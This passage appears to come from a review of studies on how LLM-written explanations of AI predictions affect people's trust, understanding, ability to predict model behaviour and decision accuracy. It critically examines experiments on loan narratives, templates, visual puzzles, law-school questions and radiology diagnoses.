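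| Trust | 3.83 | 3.92 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The rise in understanding is the same as before, but the rise in trust is only a tenth of a point and could easily be chance. Truss and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of no effect. The first round has half the data and compares different people, so its estimates are much less precise. The plausible range for trust (−0.13 to 0.32) includes the original 0.26. Among people who passed every attention check, the rise in trust was 0.28, which just missed significance (p = 0.055). These results suggest that the text made people feel they understood more whether or not they had a comparison, but that the evidence for higher trust depends on the comparison.

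The headline experiment by Sharma and colleagues had a similar result, since explanations raised trust only when people ranked the responses against each other. However, the response without an explanation in those rankings began with the placebic opening about careful thought, which some participants said made them trust it less. The ranking may therefore show that people prefer an explanation to an empty claim, which is a weaker result than preferring an explanation to nothing. In their comments, some people gave the lack of an explanation as a reason for distrust and others as a reason for trust.

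Most readers see only one explanation, but side-by-side results are still useful when they show *which* of two answers people come to trust.

Łajewska and Balog designed their study around that question. They studied the kind of answer AI search tools give, a few sentences that an LLM writes from documents it has retrieved. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers to the same query. In each pair, the better answer drew on relevant documents, while the weaker one either covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the LLM's memory alone. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again after seeing an explanatory note on each answer.

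The notes were always truthful, even when the answer was weak. Better answers came with their sources or a statement that they covered several aspects of the topic. Weaker answers came with a warning, for instance that the answer had no traceable origin. The warnings were fixed sentences, one with a blank for the missing topics, so they were closer to templates than to LLM explanations.

The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. In 69 cases a worker switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Fixed sentences can evidently shift trust toward better answers if they report what is wrong with an answer as well as what is right.

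A note saying that nobody can trace an answer comes close to telling workers which answer to pick. Workers also always saw both answers, so the study can't show whether a warning would lower trust in an answer shown alone. The result rests largely on six of the 21 workers, who made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Even with the notes, in 135 cases workers did not trust the better answer more. Their comments suggest why: some preferred an answer that was clearer or more practical, some relied on what they already knew, and some saw no need for sources on matters of taste.

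### Feeling informed and being informed

People who understand a system better will arguably also trust it more sensibly. A reader who knows why a model made a prediction can compare the reasons with what she knows and accept or reject the prediction accordingly. For example, if she learns that the yellow area on the circuit board is where the model detected a fault, she can check whether there is a component there or just empty board. Without that knowledge, she can only accept the prediction or ignore it. If explanations work this way, a rise in perceived understanding is good, even if trust rises with it.

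*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes an assumption shared by much of the field, "that we trust what we understand", and finds it incomplete because people may also need trust precisely where explaining is difficult. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of trust studies, discusses the idea that explanations increase trust, which Kästner and colleagues call the "explainability-trust hypothesis". The survey points out that this covers only half of an explanation's purpose, since a good explanation should also lower trust when it exposes problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. A study that measures success by increased trust would score such an explanation as a failure.

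The main objection to the argument is that it requires real understanding, while the ratings measure how well people feel they understand. People tend to believe they understand a system in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) argues that a clear explanation can strengthen this illusion by encouraging people to generalise from it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists studies in which non-experts generalised from an explanation of one decision to the whole model. Someone who reads that being 22 helped a loan applicant might conclude that the model favours young people, although the scores describe only that applicant.

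Readers can also feel informed by a text that is wrong. Some LLM narratives of that applicant's scores presented her age as counting against her when it counted in her favour. A reader who hadn't seen the scores couldn't detect this error from the text, and could sincerely agree that they understood how the model works. Their rating would look the same as one from someone who had read a correct text.

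Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83 percent of the justifications, although a second model had written these without seeing the first model's reasoning. They said yes for only 57 percent of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. Truss and colleagues accept that their results could reflect either better understanding or the illusion of it, and they recommend adding comprehension checks and error-finding tasks.

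In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI system. One group got no explanations. The other four could explore the same set of explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. These four groups found the explanations about equally clear, complete and useful. But the GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the others at identifying the three inputs that mattered most to the model, as ranked by SHAP.

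He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, and their result is consistent with one. But their check asked people which inputs had most influenced *their own* decision, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. Asking which inputs had most influenced the *model* would have been a fairer test.

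## Tests of what readers have understood

On some comprehension questions, people who read an LLM's prose do much better than people who read a technical chart. But LLM explanations have done very little to help people predict what an AI model will do in a new case. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which LLMs took the test in place of people.

### Predicting what a model will do

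Tests of simulatability take two forms. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both. One of their counterfactual items concerned a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model had labelled this one positive:

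> Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two.

Participants had to predict the label for an altered version:

> Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two.

The answer is still positive. LIME's explanation of the original listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words and "sucks" as the main negative one. The positive words are still there after the change, and "bothers" is similar to "sucks", so a reader can work out that the label should stay the same. Three of six answers were right before people saw explanations, and five of six with explanations from LIME or one other method.

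People can score well on a prediction test without understanding the model. An explanation of the case they have to predict can give the answer away, and if the model is nearly always right, they can work out the true answer and ignore the model. Hase and Bansal used different cases for explanation and testing in the forward test, included as many wrong outputs as right ones, and measured accuracy before and after people saw the explanations.

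The 32 participants were students with some background in computer science or statistics. They saw five kinds of explanation, none written by an LLM, and there were only two clear gains. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 points when the model predicted people's incomes from tables of personal data. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised participants' accuracy by almost 10 points on counterfactual questions.

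Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict whether participants then answered correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 (out of 7) was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is therefore possible, but this result is weak support for using ratings in place of a test.

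LLM explanations can also be vague. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore distinguish *generality*, whether the reader can apply an explanation to other inputs, from *precision*, whether what the reader infers is true of the model. For example, "She is a good risk because of her circumstances" has almost no generality, while "The model approves everyone under 25" is very general but will mislead the reader about many applicants if it is false.

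In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers took a counterfactual test of GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. They saw a yes/no question, a "robot's" answer to it and a follow-up question. They then had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, whether or not they agreed with it. Accuracy was 61.4 percent without the explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference of about 14 right answers in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

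The volunteers' comments help explain why the gain was so small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. Often it was about something else, or the follow-up was so similar to the original question that people had already guessed correctly. Some explanations misled people. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer.

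### Comprehension questions about a loan

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked easier questions and got a much better result. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2025) is one of the main sources for the claim that narratives improve understanding. GPT-4 turned SHAP scores into narratives of at most eight sentences. The 66 lay readers surveyed found the narrative a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2 percent of cases. They could only answer yes or no and had no other explanation to compare it with, so the figure is weak evidence of quality.

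A separate survey of 68 people tested comprehension. Each person did four tasks about loan applicants twice, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart, with a different applicant each time.

| Task | Narrative | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the sentence that best summarises why the applicant got this rating | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Say how a change in two inputs would probably affect the model's decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
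| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide on the loan | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The 50-point gap in the first row is the largest effect in this field, but the task favored people who read the narratives. The prompt told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary, so these readers could match one summary to another, while people with a chart had to compose their own. Still, the result shows that most lay readers could not get the main point from a SHAP chart and that most could get it from prose.

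The second task is the closest to counterfactual simulation, and the gap shrinks to 16 points. Martens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for narratives. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. SHAP scores also don't directly provide the information needed for this task, since they describe only the applicant as she is. The small difference on the third task could easily be due to chance.

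The loan decision had no right answer. Participants imagined working for a bank that accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness, and the same share agreed with the model whichever explanation they saw. Martens and colleagues take this to mean that people understood the model's reasons but made different decisions. At least in this small sample, the narratives did not persuade more people to agree with the model. That would be desirable only where the model was wrong, and the survey did not separate those cases from the ones where it was right.

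In the same survey, 72.1 percent of people said that narratives helped them understand a prediction faster. But they took 10.6 percent longer to answer with a narrative than with a chart, although this difference was not significant.

At least one of the narratives also wrongly described its applicant as living in "their own house", when the table of his details lists him as renting.

### Templates that answer questions

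Martens and colleagues had no template condition, so their survey can't show whether people needed an LLM's prose or just sentences instead of a chart. An earlier system, TalkToModel, replies with templates and uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a command, such as one that ranks the inputs by importance. A program runs the command and puts the result into a template. Slack, Krishna and colleagues chose templates so that the replies could not contain invented information (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022).

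They compared it with a point-and-click dashboard for a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could say that they couldn't work out the answer.

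| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct when they answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct when they answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers answered about 79 percent of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 percent with the dashboard, with unanswered questions counted as wrong. They and the professionals were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question instead of 159.

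These questions test how easily people can find a fact. With TalkToModel, participants could type the question more or less as written and read the answer in the reply. Two questions about the most important inputs took several steps on the dashboard and accounted for nearly half of all dashboard mistakes. Finding facts is useful but easier than predicting what the model will do. A template might have matched GPT-4 on the summary task, since a fixed sentence can name the inputs that mattered most.

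Preference did not fully match performance here either. Every answer the professionals gave with TalkToModel was right, but only 53.8 percent of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data.

### Learning a strategy

Another test of understanding is whether people can apply what they have read to new problems. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find a fault in as few tests as possible. "Ultra strong" is an old term for a machine-learning system that can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying examples alone.

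In the main task, one component of an electrical circuit is faulty. The learner chooses where to connect an extra power source, and whether a lamp lights up narrows down where the fault is. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it was expected to give:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. Since some circuits have no perfect test, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available choice always earned 1.

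All participants practised with feedback. One group of 40 got nothing more, a second group of 62 also read LLM explanations, and a third group of 42 also read short expert explanations. Everyone then solved 15 new problems: five with circuits, five with blocked water pipes and five on finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all three types.

In the preregistered tests, the explanations made no significant difference for circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. On circuits, those who had read the expert text did better than those who had only practised (by 1.08 standard deviations, p = 0.046) and those who had read the LLM text (by 0.97, p = 0.038). The LLM text was not significantly better than practice alone (p = 0.75).

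The benefit of the expert text is tentative but worth testing further. It rests on about 19 people per group, sorted by their result on a single trial, and the researchers also tried dividing people by reading time. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights in their feedback, so the text was not the only difference from practice alone.

Three LLM judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, had rated texts from the same LLM system above handwritten templates that helped people learn in two earlier projects, on a game and on a sorting method. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, but high scores on these don't guarantee that a learner can use the text. The expert texts were brief and kept to the rule for choosing a test, while the LLM texts were longer. Ai and colleagues suspect that following a long explanation took more effort than solving the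 problem without one.

High scores did not guarantee accuracy either. For one of the three lessons, several of the top-scoring LLM texts had a serious error because they did not account for the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

### When LLMs take the test

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 2,730 judgments, that found no gain in accuracy from LLM explanations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and made every judgment, so this was not a user study.

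The explanations concerned a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. The LLM judges saw the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP scores, with or without a text describing them. In the fourth row of the table, only the five earlier weeks that the judges studied first came with texts.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
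| The same task, in an experiment with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict which way the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Lukassen and colleagues call the first task forward simulatability, but participants judge how wrong the forecast is rather than predict what it will be. The third task is an ordinary counterfactual test. None of the small gains is statistically significant, though the margins of error are wide enough that a moderate benefit is still possible.

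Only the last row shows a clear effect, and it is harmful. The researchers had altered the inputs so that past consumption looked far too low in winter or far too high in summer. The LLM texts described the resulting scores as if they made sense, and the judges caught half as many of the bad forecasts.

As a placebic control, the judges received a text written about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.95 with the right text (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the wrong text (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two texts. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise is about a tenth of a point and adding text to the same numbers changed confidence little or not at all in the other experiments. Accuracy with the wrong text was 45.8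 percent, no worse than with no text, so the judges probably relied mostly on the numbers for their answers.

### Can LLMs stand in for readers?

Researchers can test many more explanations on LLM judges than on people, because LLMs are cheap and don't get tired. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested how well LLMs can stand in for people by giving seven of them an experiment that people had already done. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation for predictions such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. The two best LLMs reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions. The LLMs did best on tasks that required a prediction and worst on questions about confidence. The original study may have been in their training data, which would make the match look better than it is. These findings suggest that the accuracy results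 from Lukassen and colleagues are a better guide to how people would respond than their confidence results.

Even the accuracy results may not carry over to people, because an LLM can read a table of SHAP scores without help. Only a third of the lay readers in the loan survey could choose the right summary from a SHAP chart. Putting the scores into prose is supposed to help readers who struggle with such charts, so testing the prose on an LLM could hide a real benefit. Lukassen and colleagues instead expect people to do worse than the LLMs, because fluent text sways people more easily. Both effects are plausible, and only a study with people can show which is larger.

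LLM judges can also get the right answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs predict how another model would classify short texts. The other model was wrong on half of the test cases, so an LLM that always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. But given only the task description and category names, LLMs scored above 70 percent on several datasets, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the other model. Explanations added little to these scores.

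Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" meant that the best-scoring "explanation" just revealed which name belonged to which label. This gives no information about how the model decides.

The results also depend on the judge. In the experiment with the "robot", Hong and Roth also tested two LLM judges on a larger set of explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 points for people. On the items that people had also answered, the LLM judge matched their yes/no answers about 60 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak LLM judges but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

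LLM judges, but not people, have been tested on templated and LLM-written text based on the same evidence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and used a feature attribution method to find the sentence that mattered most to each answer. A template quoted that sentence, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same kind of evidence as a fluent explanation. GPT-5-mini used these explanations to predict the model's answer to another question about the passage. The template raised its accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and the rewritten version by only 1.7 to 2.4.

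The small models' own step-by-step reasoning helped even more, by 18 to 24 points. But most of the gain remained when GPT-5-mini read one model's reasoning and predicted a different model's answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from help with the passage rather than from information about a particular model.

If the template's advantage holds for people, making an explanation more fluent can make it less informative. It may not hold, because people might skim a long quotation that an LLM reads in full, or find the rewritten sentence easier to remember. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their results match human understanding. A study could test this directly by giving people the same templates, rewritten texts and follow-up questions.

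## Accuracy of decisions with and without an explanation

An LLM explanation usually comes with an AI's answer, and the answer alone can improve people's decisions. In experiments with an answer-only baseline, adding an LLM explanation made no clear difference to accuracy when people judged strangers' incomes and school results or solved visual puzzles, but it made a large difference on questions from a law school admission test. This may be because explanations help when readers can use them to check the answer, though the evidence is mixed.

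### Incomes and school results

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 320 participants from an online platform. They preregistered the prediction that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

Half the participants judged whether American adults earned more than $108,000 a year, using old census records with the dollar amounts adjusted for inflation. The other half judged whether secondary school students would pass a course. For each case, participants saw a table of facts, such as education and working hours, and a prediction from GPT-4o. They chose one of the two answers, rated their confidence and then learned whether they were right. Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice cases.

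For each task, one group of 40 participants saw only the prediction, and three more groups of 40 also saw a text by GPT-4o. The prompts for the three texts differed only in their last instruction. One asked for an explanation, another for a brief explanation in "a persuasive style", and the third for one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". GPT-4o made the predictions itself and had no feature scores to describe, so all three texts were justifications.

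One case was a 28-year-old woman with a degree who worked 28 hours a week as an executive and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Her short hours are a reason to doubt this, but all three texts about her explained them away. The neutral one mentioned the bonuses and stock options that executives often get, and the persuasive one suggested a high hourly wage. The extreme one called her hours "a strategic choice" and said she wielded her degree "like a sword of triumph". The table contained no information about her bonuses or hourly wage, so readers could not check these claims.

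The texts did not measurably change accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone produces values around 1. The prediction that persuasive text would lower accuracy was therefore also not supported.

A small effect is still possible. With 80 people per condition and 20 decisions each, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups' average accuracy by roughly three percentage points or more in either direction. A benefit of two points could therefore go undetected, though one of ten probably would not have.

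The texts changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People relied on the AI significantly more with the neutral text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the mildly persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance dropped back with the extreme text, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich's team looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. With explanations, people followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a similar increase for both right and wrong answers.

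It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction is right, so

accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of predictions that are right, c is how often people follow the right ones and w is how often they follow the wrong ones. GPT-4o was right about 67 to 69 percent of the time for the students and 72 to 76 percent for the adults, so take a = 0.7. If c and w both rise by 5 points, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, which is too little for this experiment to detect. If w rises more than about 2.3 times as much as c, accuracy falls.

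Persuasive text may also have had drawbacks. About 30 percent of people who saw the prediction alone and 31 percent of those who saw the neutral text did better than the AI, compared with 23 percent and 24 percent for the two persuasive texts. These differences are not significant. People took longer to answer after the extreme text, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

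### Visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three studies with university students in technical subjects and paid them for each correct answer. Two of the studies used RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Participants had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options.

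In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. In one half of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the answers and explained them in text. In the other half, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, provided the answers, and a heatmap showed which parts of the image most affected each answer. The researchers told the students that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time.

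| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Adding the explanation did not raise it further (p = 0.960), but confidence rose only after the explanation (p = 0.010). After the explanation, accuracy was unchanged at 33.7 percent when the AI was wrong and went from 64.8 to 62.0 percent when it was right.

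These figures combine text and heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of LLM writing. The design may also have weakened the explanations' effect, because participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw one. Participants tended to keep answers they felt sure of. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time if they had given the lowest confidence rating, and 36 percent of the time if they had given the highest. The extra confidence at the end could also come from looking at the puzzle a third time, and the study had no group that got a third look without an explanation to test this.

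The second study avoided these problems. Each of the 100 students saw only one of five conditions, with 20 students per condition, and answered each of ten difficult puzzles once. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

Students without AI got 24.6 percent right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences between them. One of these groups saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw either Claude's text, a heatmap, or the probability that DCNet gave to each option. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60 percent.

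Cohen and colleagues also split accuracy into two rates. *Agreement* is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right. *Recovery* is how often they chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong, which is harder than just rejecting the AI's answer because six other panels are also wrong. The group with Claude's text had an agreement rate of 84.2 percent and a recovery rate of 16.2 percent, the lowest recovery rate of the four groups. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten, so this group's overall accuracy was 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57 percent. The group with probabilities agreed less often (75.8 percent) but recovered more often (37.5 percent). The differences in recovery were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

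It is hard to attribute any of these differences to the type of explanation, because the groups also saw answers from different AI systems. Claude supplied the answers for the text group, and DCNet supplied them for the heatmap and probability groups. The answer-only group saw five answers from each system. The researchers also selected the ten puzzles separately for each group. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's, or the puzzles it answered may have been harder. A better test would give every group the same puzzles and AI answers.

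A simple rule would have done better than any of the displays. It accepted DCNet's answer if the most likely option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the participant's own answer. With the probability group's answers, this rule would have scored 69.5 percent. The researchers set the threshold before looking at how participants performed, but the result is a calculation from 20 people's answers, and nobody has tested the rule live. The result still suggests that knowing when to defer to the AI can matter more than how its answer is explained.

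### Law school questions

The third study had a very different result. Eighty students, 20 in each group, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For each question, they had to analyse a short argument and choose one of four statements. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose six questions it got right and four it got wrong.

| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
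|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The LLM explanation raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. The two rates show how:

LLM explanation: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 53.5 + 19.0 = 72.5

Answer only: 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 37.5 + 11.0 = 48.5

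Students gained 16 of the 24 points by accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 by correcting more of its wrong ones. This suggests that they learned something from the explanations that helped them judge the answers, since they would have corrected fewer wrong answers if the explanations had only made them trust the AI more.

The gap is partly due to the answer-only group doing poorly. They would have scored 60 percent by accepting every answer, but they rejected more than a third of the right ones. The group with LLM explanations was the only one to beat 60 percent. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how well the students would have done alone.

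The evidence for better recovery is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. The study measured recovery on only four questions, which gave 80 answers per group. The rates correspond to 38 correct answers with LLM explanations and 22 with the answer alone. The paper also reports the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for both recovery and accuracy. (H measures how far the groups' rankings differ.) Two different measures would be very unlikely to give the same figure, so one is probably a copying error. A rough check that treats every answer as independent gives a statistic of about 33 for accuracy and about 7 for recovery (p ≈ 0.07), so the reported figure probably belongs to accuracy.

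Students also rated the LLM explanations highest for understanding and clarity, so preference matched performance on this task. But the ratings were a poor guide to how much the text helped. LLM text averaged 4.10 out of 5 for understanding on the puzzles, where it had no measurable benefit, and 4.40 on the LSAT, where it raised accuracy by 24 points.

The LLM's lead over the experts may have come from covering more of the answer options. The researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four options and how it related to the argument. They showed the output unedited, so students apparently read about every option. The expert explanations came from an earlier study, which took them from a preparation guide and shortened them to at most two sentences. If students saw the expert's comments on only the AI's chosen answer, the LLM explanations had an advantage unrelated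 to how well they were written.

The probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The model had also written these numbers in reply to the prompt, and the researchers could not compare them with its internal scores.

### Radiologists and ratings between users

Two other studies report better decisions with LLM explanations, but neither compares them with a bare AI answer.

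*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, typing in their own diagnoses. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a standard reply with a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis (a "chain of thought"). Truss and colleagues cite the study as evidence that LLM text can improve diagnosis.

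| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 75% | 5.0 points (p = 0.150) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (p = 0.446) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard reply (p = 0.040). But GPT-4 was also right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. If every radiologist accepted that extra correct diagnosis, it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

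Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step explanation still outperformed the standard reply (p = 0.016). When they compared only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

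They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. This holds when it is compared with the list of five, whose first diagnosis radiologists followed most of the time even when it was wrong. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard reply, so the conclusion doesn't hold for that comparison.

The results for correct diagnoses also fit this conclusion poorly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, radiologists followed the diagnosis 91 percent of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 90 percent with the standard reply. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation contained errors, they followed it 94 percent of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 81 percent with the standard reply. If radiologists had been checking the steps, the errors should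 have made them more doubtful. The cases differed between formats, so this is only weak evidence, but the step-by-step explanations seem more likely to have persuaded radiologists than to have helped them check the diagnosis.

The standard reply averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, while the step-by-step explanation averaged 189 words. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. GPT-4 on its own did better than any group of radiologists.

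The other study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is about "trust evaluation", which means predicting how much one member of a network trusts another from the ratings that other members have exchanged. The term does not refer to trust in AI. In the study, 20 volunteers answered 12 of these prediction questions twice, once with an LLM's step-by-step reasoning and once without. With the reasoning, their accuracy was 28.97 percent higher and their confidence 24.73 percent higher.

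Wang and colleagues hid the LLM's final answer to encourage the volunteers to read carefully, so the study compared an explanation with no help at all. A reader who follows the reasoning to its last step can usually guess the missing answer, so the gain may come from the answer rather than the explanation. The volunteers were also new to the subject, and the text may have taught them the rules of the task. The researchers would have needed a third condition, with the answer but no reasoning, to separate these effects.

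### Whether readers can check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify whether the AI's answer is correct.

The main example is a maze, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. This can take a long time to work out, but if an AI answers yes and draws a route, a person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The check can confirm that a route exists, but a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast.

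When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its answer when it is, and otherwise solves the problem alone. Then

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is how often the AI is right and h is how often the person is right alone. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent, better than either alone.

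Most explanations don't let people check the AI's answer. If a model highlights the words that made it call a film review positive, the reader learns what influenced the model but not whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, people with AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

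The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they judged which explanations allowed checking, so newer studies are a fairer test of it.

The experiment on incomes and grades fits the theory well. Neither a table of facts nor a paragraph about executives' bonuses can show whether someone earns more than $108,000. Fok and Weld point out that chance limits how well anyone can check a prediction about a person, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

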